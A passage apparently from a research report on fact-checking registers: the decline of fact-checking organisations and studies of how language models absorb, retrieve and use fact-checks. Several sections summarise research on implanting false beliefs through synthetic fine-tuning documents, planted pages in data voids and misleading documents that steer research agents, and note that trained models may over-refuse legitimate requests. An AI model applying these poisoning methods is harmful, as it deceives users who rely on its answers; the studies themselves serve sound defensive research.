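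On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced it was phasing out the display along with six others, such as those for vehicle listings and estimated salaries. It said people didn't use them much and that removing them would simplify the page. The ranking of the fact-checks would stay the same. A spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that the change was a "minor cleanup" affecting a very small percentage of results, and that tests had found no effect on traffic to the pages.

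Fact-checkers objected that Google gave them no warning. According to Poynter (2025), Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish organisation Maldita complained that Google hadn't consulted the people who supplied the fact-checks for free. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) argues that the generic results that replaced the summaries can be confusing or misleading because they leave out the conclusion. Full Fact also suspects that commercial competition in AI and pressure from the US administration influenced Google, though it admits it doesn't know the reason. Both sides have interests here, since Google wants control of its results page and Full Fact received Google funding for its technical tools from 2019 to 2025.

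Google's finding about traffic doesn't cover people who never clicked, and the summary was most useful to them. Without the summary, a fact-check whose headline is a question may appear in search results with no answer, as in the third case in the break-even table.

The labels still have other uses. Fact-checkers have added them to more than 250,000 articles, and Google is keeping Fact Check Explorer, its search tool for fact-checks. Bill Adair of Duke University, who helped create ClaimReview, wants fact-checkers to keep using it so that technology companies aren't the only ones with a database of fact-checks. The former Google employee who wrote the Indicator article is less hopeful about search, and thinks language models made the withdrawal "inevitable" in some ways because Google no longer needs claims and ratings in separate fields.

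### Fact-checkers in 2026

Fact-checking organisations are losing money and staff, which limits how many claims they can answer. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid outside organisations to rate posts, but in January 2025 it announced that it was ending this programme in the United States. Organisations elsewhere were also affected. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that Meta was the main source of revenue for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center.

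By June 2025, the number of fact-checks published that year was already down by about 6%, according to *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025). The *Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after nearly 20 years, when its main writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025. The column was one of the four sources that Guess, Nyhan and Reifler had counted as national fact-checkers in 2016. The number of active fact-checking projects is falling slowly, with a net loss of four in the first five months of 2026, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab (2026).

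The International Fact-Checking Network (2026) surveyed its members in February 2026, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied. Poynter, which runs the network, reports larger audiences in 2025 but more layoffs, narrower coverage and heavier reliance on grants. The survey may make the situation look better than it is, because organisations that had closed couldn't answer. In June, the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, told its conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

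Fact-checkers also face political attacks. In October 2026, several Albanian media outlets questioned the independence of the fact-checker Faktoje, using financial statements it publishes voluntarily. Faktoje links the attacks to its work for Meta's programme, including its fact-checks of claims about recent protests, according to *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026), a statement by EFCSN, a European association of fact-checkers.

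Even a well-equipped organisation can fact-check only a small part of what circulates. During the British election campaign of 2024, Full Fact's software analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts, and its staff reached about 217 verdicts, or one for every 660 items. Most of those items probably contained nothing false, so this ratio doesn't show what share of falsehoods Full Fact missed. In 2025, Full Fact published just over 750 fact-checks and related pieces (Full Fact, 2026). An organisation that can write so few entries gains little by writing one about a claim that hardly anyone is searching for.

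## What AI models learn from registers in their training data

Language models can learn to reject false claims from text that labels them false, and they also reject some claims that weren't in the text. But models also absorb some of what unreliable sources claim, and a correction can fix a model's answer to a direct question without fixing its answers to questions that depend on the same fact. The main audit of published fact-checks found that models rejected fact-checked falsehoods more often than unchecked ones, though the fact-checks may not have caused the difference.

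### What training on an entry rewards

For a text of n tokens, training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is lower when the model gives each token a higher probability:

−[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

This formula doesn't measure truth. A model could learn to predict the claim and verdict in the margarine entry perfectly without changing its answer to a question about margarine's ingredients, because the question doesn't contain the words that lead up to the claim and verdict in the entry.

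The entry might also strengthen a link between margarine and plastic inside the model, as the referential theory of illusory truth suggests repetition does in people. Or the model might learn that the claim is wrong and apply this when somebody asks what to put on toast. Checking whether the model can complete the entry won't show which happened, so researchers have to ask different questions.

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, an early test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Its 817 questions show how a model answers, but not which training texts led to the answers.

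Web text contains many false claims alongside their denials, yet models trained on it tend to assign a higher probability to the correct answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) discusses a possible reason, that reducing the loss amounts to compressing the text. Encoding a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that has learned to multiply can encode every correct product in few bits, but it has to memorise random mistakes one by one. A consistent mistake, such as always adding one to the product, also follows a rule and takes few more bits than the truth. By this reasoning, training filters out scattered errors but not coherent falsehoods, so a conspiracy theory whose parts support one another might survive training better than an isolated error.

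### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

If a model could learn which sources are reliable, it might absorb less from the others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They wrote six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, such as when the person was born and what they did. They then replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so a question about Cleopatra became "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen".

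Separate one-line definitions linked the aliases to names. Each definition began with a random six-character tag, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags meant nothing to the model beforehand, so any difference in how it came to treat them had to come from the fine-tuning.

In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions and on questions with answers. Each definition carried one of two tags, the first for definitions that always agreed with the answers and the second for those that never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link the alias "abc" to Socrates when, according to the answers, abc had lived in the United Kingdom.

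In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. This time the training data included no questions, so the tag was the only hint about which definitions to trust. Finally, they asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came from how much it used each kind when answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with different tags and aliases, and described the differences as small but significant.

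The model also absorbed some of the unreliable definitions, even though using them could only hurt its performance on the training questions. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a misleading definition than on aliases with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the model probably absorbed these definitions because the alias and the wrong name appeared next to each other. A register entry puts "margarine" next to "plastic" in the same way.

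In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. A reader who judged sources by their record would do better with the reliable tag. The reliable tag did come out ahead when the researchers merged the two stages into one, but they write that they are unsure how to explain the original result. The experiment's evidence that a good record makes a model absorb more is therefore weaker than its evidence that a bad record makes a model absorb less.

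Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. Tags that were right only half the time made no difference. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the occasional wrong definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than the occasional right ones under the mostly unreliable tag. If this happens with real websites, models would also absorb the mistakes of a register with a good record. Years of accurate pages on the CDC's site might make models more likely to absorb the claims on its rewritten page about vaccines and autism.

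Another of their tests comes closer to a fact-check. They dropped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked who an alias stood for, the model gave the name more often if the definition had used "is". But it did no better with "is" than with "is not" on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country they had lived in. The model may have learned the denied links as much as the asserted ones, or it may not have learned either well enough to answer such questions.

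### Why the tags might work

One possible explanation involves gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would change the model's parameters. If the gradient of a definition points the same way as the gradient of a related question and answer, learning the definition also improves the answer. Researchers measure the agreement with the cosine of the angle between the two:

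cos θ = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found higher values for definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on those definitions. The effect of the tags also weakened when each training step averaged over more examples, as this explanation predicts. But the model then did worse on everything, so the test isn't conclusive.

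Alternatively, the model might store each definition with its tag and check the tag when answering. The researchers tested this by training simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity while it processed a question. The classifiers failed with the standard word order. This suggests that a tag affects how much the model learns from a definition during training but isn't stored with the definition for later use. A register's verdict might work similarly. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes instead that the model infers that a source is reliable because this best explains the other texts it trains on.

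The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. Today's leading models may therefore be more sensitive to a source's record, but the experiment used artificial definitions of random aliases, which are very different from the web pages those models train on.

### Marking sources in pretraining

Developers could also mark the source of every document when they first train a model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing each page's web address before its text. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters learned faster this way. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Adding scores for each document's educational quality made no noticeable difference.

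An address helps a model more than a judgment of quality does. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that addresses mainly serve to group documents from the same source, and the random tags in the definition experiment did the same. A label seems to help if it lets the model learn what a source's texts have in common, so Full Fact's address could be more useful to a model than a badge marking the page as trustworthy.

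However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that source labels made models worse at some tasks, because the models became less able to work out from a short text what kind of text it was. All three papers are about general performance, so they don't show whether labelling registers of debunked claims would make a model less likely to repeat those claims.

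### How much text it takes to implant a falsehood

The prediction that registers spread misinformation would be most worrying for AI if a few mentions of a false claim could change a model's answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a model with 70 billion parameters. For each one, they used another AI to write 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

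After fine-tuning, the model applied the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. It usually kept asserting them even when another AI argued against them or the researchers told it that its training had included something false. Models asserted extremely implausible claims less consistently. One model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

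The false facts typically began to appear in the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A handful of register entries contains far less text, and every entry rejects the claim. Registers alone are therefore unlikely to implant false claims in this way, though the amount of text needed may differ between fine-tuning and a model's original training.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the people and institutions mentioned in the documents. It made no difference whether these were famous or fictional, or whether the documents mentioned any at all. This seems to conflict with the experiment on tags, but the model in that experiment had seen evidence of each source's record, whereas all the documents in this one supported the same falsehood. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the false fact clearly.

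The context in which a model learns a falsehood may matter too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained on documents that each followed a list of the relevant false facts. The model asserted those facts when its input listed them, but gave them up more easily when challenged than models trained on documents without a list. Those models had also trained on at least 20 times as many documents per fact, so the list may not explain the difference.

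### Posts about arson, false and corrected

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared false posts with corrected ones. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on either the false posts, corrected versions of them or unrelated background text, with three training runs for each. The posts made up less than 2% of the training tokens. The trained models answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The researchers also asked the models how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether the answers were above 50 and above 100. The true figure is 24.

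| Trained on | Answers asserting arson arrests | Threshold decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Background text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |

The corrected posts did little or nothing to spread the arson story, since the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. They also led to fewer wrong decisions than the background text did. Both results favour the protection prediction. But none of the models gave the correct figure of 24, and the experiment covered only one family of claims. A corrected post also differs from a register entry because it can tell the true story without quoting the false one.

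The wording of the posts mattered more than the figure they gave. In a further experiment, passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described "arrests for arson" led models to assert arson arrests in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the false figure of 183 but described the charges correctly never led models to assert this. A fact-check that corrects only the number could therefore leave the claim of mass arson uncorrected.

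Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair models after training them on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Further training on text that left out the affected countries didn't help. In one test, the models gave a false capital for 146 of 165 prompts afterward, up from 121. Training on the correct statements restored the direct answers, which suggests that a falsehood shouldn't be left unmentioned once a model has learned it.

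The repair was less complete than the direct answers suggested. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program tries to find a country's capital among eight cities, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. One set of models had trained on false capitals in place of the true ones. After extra training to correct this, they preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the program found it only 10.8% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected from random guessing. With models that had never learned the false capitals, the program succeeded 88.4% of the time after the same extra training.

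This resembles the continued influence effect in people, but the cause was probably different. The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the models were rarely still following the falsehood. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost random. When the original training put the false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the damage was much smaller, and the program found the right capital 82.7% of the time after correction. Web text is closer to this case because it usually contains true accounts as well.

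### Model immunization

Some researchers want to use registers deliberately to train models. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model immunization", based on the way psychologists inoculate people by showing them weakened falsehoods with refutations. Developers would fine-tune a model on data in which 5–10% is false claims paired with corrections and the rest is ordinary truthful material.

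Raza and colleagues say every false claim must carry a clear label, because without one the "vaccine" would be misinformation. They also recommend storing the claims separately so that no system can retrieve them as facts. They want the claims to cover many subjects, hoping the model will learn to recognise typical patterns of misinformation, such as invented citations.

Researchers fine-tuned four small models, with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, on a mix of 1,611 false claims and about 30,600 truthful questions and answers. The false claims came from sources including Snopes, the news agency AFP and the fact-checking site Health Feedback. On average, the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims after fine-tuning, up from 45.8%, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only half a point.

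The researchers tried different doses on one of the models:

| Share of false claims in the data | TruthfulQA accuracy | New false claims rejected | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. At 20%, the model rejected slightly more false claims than at 10%, but its general knowledge got worse.

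Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of scientific ones and 62% of political ones. The last two rates are still higher than the 41.5% to 51% at which the four original models rejected the main set of new claims, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of verdicts.

The immunized models may simply have learned to say "false" more often. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Suppose the models originally rejected 10% of true claims (an invented figure) and 45.8% of false ones. If the share of true claims they rejected had risen to 32% after immunization, they would be no better at telling true from false than before, as measured by the discrimination measure d′. The same problem affected the early studies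 of the *Bad News* game. Raza and colleagues warn that immunized models might refuse legitimate questions about subjects like vaccines.

The comparison also lacks models fine-tuned only on the truthful material, because the zero-dose model is the original model. Some of the change may therefore have come from the fine-tuning itself.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Beyond Belief*, and also measured the harm to legitimate tasks. They used two models that can carry out actions, such as sending a payment, in a simulation. They fine-tuned the models to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real deceptions adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages. Before each action, the models rated how credible the message was.

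| | Original model | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on false and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful actions | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama, legitimate actions completed | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma, harmful actions | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma, legitimate actions completed | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |

Meta's Llama became much safer and handled legitimate work almost as well as before. Google's Gemma became even safer but failed to complete about one in six legitimate requests. Training only on genuine notices made both models more likely to do harm, which shows how much a comparison group can matter.

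The protection was weaker without the credibility question. Llama carried out 70.9% of the harmful actions and Gemma 43.8%, though Llama's results varied a lot between training runs. A model may need a reminder to judge a message before it uses what it has learned about false ones.

### Do published fact-checks reach the models?

Researchers chose the training data in all these experiments. A 2026 audit, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, instead examined what four leading models had learned from the open web. It tested them on 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations (covert propaganda campaigns), collecting 2,268 responses, an average of nine per model for each fabrication. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it as true in 3%. The other 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the claim was true.

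The rejection rate was 93% for fabrications that at least one fact-checker certified by the International Fact-Checking Network had debunked, and 76% for the rest. According to the audit, a single published fact-check can shift a model from hedging to outright rejection.

The number of responses makes the 17-point gap look more precise than it is. If every fabrication received the same number of responses, an overall rate of 81% implies that only about 16 to 21 of the 63 had been fact-checked. Responses about the same fabrication also tend to be alike. In the worst case, where they are identical, the gap's margin of error would also be about 17 points.

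Fact-checkers also prefer claims that are spreading, which journalists, researchers and governments are more likely to have written about too. As a hypothetical example, suppose that fact-checks make no difference and that models reject 98% of well-known fabrications and 70% of obscure ones. If 82% of the fact-checked fabrications and 21% of the others were well known, models would reject 93% of the first group and 76% of the second, the same rates as in the audit. Fact-checkers may also avoid claims that are hard to disprove, which models probably find harder too.

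The best evidence for a causal effect is that models tended to repeat a correction's particular vocabulary when the correction was available during their training period. The fabrication's fame alone wouldn't explain this. But the audit describes this analysis as exploratory, and a model that would have rejected the fabrication anyway could still use a fact-checker's phrases. The words might also have come from newspapers that quoted the fact-check, though the register would still have contributed in that case.

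One fact-check could matter even though Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a falsehood, because they were mostly working against what the model had already learned. A fact-check usually supports the same answer as the rest of the training data, and a model that hedges about a fabrication needs only a little more evidence to reject it. One fact-check can also lead to many copies, since other sites quote it and registers borrow from each other.

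Comparing how different models treat the same fabrications would give more convincing evidence. Suppose one model's training data ended just before a fact-check appeared and a similar model's ended just after. If the second model rejected that claim much more often, but not unchecked claims of the same age, the difference would be hard to explain by how well known the claim was. Fact-checkers could strengthen the test by randomizing the order in which they publish fact-checks of similar claims.

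The audit is somewhat better evidence against the prediction that registers spread misinformation than for the prediction that they protect against it. If fact-checks taught models to repeat fabrications, models should have done worse on the fact-checked ones, unless the fame of those fabrications hid the effect. But models did better on them, and seldom repeated any of the fabrications.

### Claims made after the training cutoff

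If models depended mainly on fact-checks in their training data, they should judge older claims better than claims made after their training cutoff. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found that several older models did the opposite. They asked five models to judge 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. Four of the models had known cutoffs:

| Model | Training cutoff | Accuracy on earlier claims | Accuracy on later claims |
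|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 66% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 73% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | December 2023 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | December 2023 | about 55% | about 55% |

Saju and colleagues suggest several reasons. OpenAI may have fine-tuned its models on newer material after the official cutoff. A claim made after the cutoff can also be about an earlier event. And models may judge claims partly by their style, such as how formal or detailed they are, which doesn't require knowledge of the event.

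The two periods may also contain different proportions of false claims, because the claims up to 2020 came from an existing research dataset and the later ones from fact-checkers' ClaimReview labels. A model that correctly judges 85% of false claims and 50% of true ones would be 74.5% accurate if 70% of the claims were false, and 81.5% accurate if 90% were. GPT-4o also gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, and its accuracy figure excludes them.

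Experiments by Kanaan and colleagues support the idea that models can spot many false claims without having seen a fact-check. The researchers had the smaller Llama 3.1 model rate 490 fact-checked false claims and 466 credible news items published since September 2024, well after its training cutoff. On a seven-point scale, the model gave the false claims an average credibility of 3.56 and the news 5.74. Removing quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians barely changed the gap.

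This weakens the audit's evidence that fact-checks in the training data cause models to reject fabrications, because models can reject them at a high rate without having seen a fact-check. But it doesn't explain why models rejected fact-checked fabrications more often than unchecked ones, unless the fact-checked ones also sounded more obviously false.

Models may still need up-to-date information when nobody asks them to judge a claim. Kanaan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Xu and Ritter, who built false assumptions into ordinary questions, such as how to protect oneself from 5G radiation. The models they tested were more likely to go along with misinformation about events after their training cutoff. A question that takes a claim for granted doesn't prompt the model to doubt it the way asking whether it is true would.

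## What AI systems do with registers they look up

Chatbots with web search can use a register entry soon after it appears, long before any model trains on it. If the entry and its verdict reach the model's input, the model usually follows the verdict. But the search may miss the entry, the system may read only part of it, or other pages may lead the model to treat the claim as true.

### From the question to the answer

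Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether margarine is one molecule away from plastic. The system first decides whether to search. If it searches, it writes a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title and a short extract called a snippet. The model answers from these snippets and from passages in any pages the system opens.

The entry shapes the answer only if every step works:

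P(answer follows the verdict) = P(search finds the entry) × P(verdict reaches the input) × P(model follows it)

Each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. If the three probabilities were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 (invented numbers), the answer would follow the entry's verdict 58% of the time. The model might still answer correctly from its training or another page.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured how much accuracy a system loses when the evidence is harder to find. They had a small model judge 293 claims using collections that contained only passages human annotators had chosen as evidence. The model then judged the same claims using full collections, such as one of about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the system search several times didn't recover the loss.

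The system also made mistakes when it had the evidence. With the small collections, it wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, even though the input contained complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model gave no verdict, and in 18 an automatic check overruled its verdict. For example, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The check detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough information".

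A system can also find the right page without reading it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had changed after their training cutoffs. When the lightest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 searched, it opened no page 53.6% of the time and relied on the search-result snippets instead. When they asked it in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, it searched PayPal's website, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

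Walters and colleagues then gave this model and six other model set-ups identical search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. Reading the page seems to help, though models may rely on snippets for different kinds of questions, which could explain part of this gap. Google's Gemma 4 also endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the same page in its input.

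Putting an entry's verdict on the same line as its claim would therefore protect machines as well as people.

Even a complete entry can have less effect when the input is long. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed evidence at different points in unrelated filler text. Five models generally judged claims less accurately as the input grew from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and more accurately when the evidence was near the beginning or the end. Input length and evidence position affected Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models, much less, so this may be a smaller problem for today's leading systems.

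### When other pages repeat the falsehood

A popular falsehood may appear on many of the pages that a search returns, and a register entry on only one. Several of those pages may have copied the same source, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models allow for this. Three models judged false claims that contradicted well-known facts, either alone or with three invented news reports that supported them:

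| Share of false claims judged true | Claim alone | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 7% | 24% | 25% |
| Gemini Flash | 6% | 31% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro | 6% | 16% | 31% |

The models accepted real changes to known facts about as often as they accepted lies, so they weren't good at telling a lie from an update. A note about where the reports came from stopped Gemini Pro from accepting any of the lies. But when it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim, which shows caution rather than an ability to tell true from false.

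None of these inputs included a fact-check. A register entry would give the model a reason to doubt the reports. Copying can also help a register, since the same explanation may persuade a model more when it appears in several registers than in one.

Even one copy of a falsehood can affect an AI system's answers. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that read many sources and write long reports. None of them reached the researchers' chosen false conclusions without a misleading document. They adopted the false conclusion 54.7% of the time on average with one such document, 61.0% with three, and 58.3% with five. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found that a single page they had planted showed up in 31% of chatbots' answers on subjects with few reliable pages.

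A register entry also repeats the claim it debunks, and repetition may lead models to rate a claim as truer, as it does with people (the illusory truth effect). *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Both groups rated statements as truer if they had already rated the same statements for another quality, such as interest.

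Newer models don't all behave this way. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four small models play a social media user who reads five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The models rated truth, importance, interest and sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement was) in separate runs, so that the researchers could check whether repetition affected truth ratings in particular.

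| Change in rating after repetition | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma's results look most like the effect seen in people, because its truth ratings rose the most when statements were repeated. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every measure. Llama rated them only slightly truer, and GPT-5 nano rated them less interesting but no truer. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements themselves did.

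These differences mean there is no general rule that repetition persuades language models. The experiment also tested only small models, and its posts included no verdicts on the claims. It shows that some models could be vulnerable to a page that repeats a claim without correcting it, but not how they would respond to an entry that rejects the claim each time it appears.

### PolitiFact's archive as a database

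DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how much a register helps when a system can search it directly. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. For each claim, the model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that it didn't have enough information.

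They scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For a rating such as "False", precision is the share of the model's "False" ratings that match PolitiFact's. Recall is the share of PolitiFact's "False" ratings that the model also gave. The two combine into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of this score over the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect model would score 1. Suppose PolitiFact rated 30% of the claims "False" and a model gave every claim that rating. Its precision for "False" would be 0.3 and its recall 1, for an F1 of 0.46. It would score 0 on the other five ratings, so its macro F1 would be 0.08.

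Standard models answering from memory alone scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering did little better. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and its smaller version by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search.

The scores are low partly because the task is hard. A model that rates a claim "Mostly false" when PolitiFact rated it "False" gets no credit, and human fact-checkers also disagree about ratings near the middle of the scale. A score of 0.27 therefore doesn't mean a model would mislead people about three quarters of the claims. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

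The largest improvement came from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, the system retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the model's input. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* compares the best score, GPT-4o's 0.90, with 0.27 from memory. Averaged over all the models, the summaries raised scores by 233%. The smallest model, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, improved by only 0.26 points.

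These summaries came from the register that also supplied the correct answers, and each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first three for 96% of claims. A model could therefore score very well by finding the matching summary and copying its last few words. If PolitiFact had made a mistake, a model that copied it would have received full credit. The test shows that models can use an entry, but it gives little evidence of whether they can check a claim independently.

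DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have tested this better, because the models would have had to draw their own conclusions from the evidence. The test also used only claims that had an entry in the database, which new rumors usually lack.

Still, many of the questions people ask are about claims a register has covered, and the experiment shows how much the answers to those depend on retrieval. PolitiFact's articles were already on the web, and GPT-4o with web search linked to the right one for 46% of the claims, so some of its improvement probably came from the same register. When the researchers also gave it the summaries, its score rose by another 0.16. A company could get a similar benefit by having its chatbot search registers directly instead of relying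 on a general web search to find them.

OpenAI's models cited mostly fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government websites. Stanford reports that NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of these sources as generally credible. But the sources leaned left on a scale from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The most common score was −0.3, which is PolitiFact's, but the sources still leaned left when DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact.

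This scale measures who shares a website, not whether its articles are biased. The lean could come from the models, the search engines or differences in which reliable sites each party's supporters share. Whatever the cause, it may put off the many Republicans who already think fact-checkers favor one side.

### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing whether its own articles change chatbots' answers. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some involved several chatbots, such as when Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane's window as real.

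All three corrected themselves about the Ryanair picture after Full Fact published its article. Grok and one Gemini model also used a fact-check to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models kept calling it real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor. Of the six errors after publication, this was the only new one, and the other five had persisted from before.

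The trial is some of the most direct evidence that entries reach chatbots, because several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact. It doesn't give an error rate, since Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked. Some answers may also have changed because chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, or because other websites had debunked the claim in the meantime. A better test would involve asking each question several times and including similar claims for which Full Fact delayed publication.

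Most of the claims were about pictures or videos, which makes the register entries harder to find. A chatbot that mistakes a fire in Glasgow for a missile attack on Tel Aviv may search for the wrong city and miss the entry.

The companies objected to how Full Fact had run the test. OpenAI pointed out that the reporters used a channel for software developers, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT app, and gave the chatbots links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date and that few people use AI in this way. Google says that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But it did this after Full Fact contacted it, when the chatbot could have found the published fact-checks, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered when the claims were new.

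### Chatbots compared with search engines

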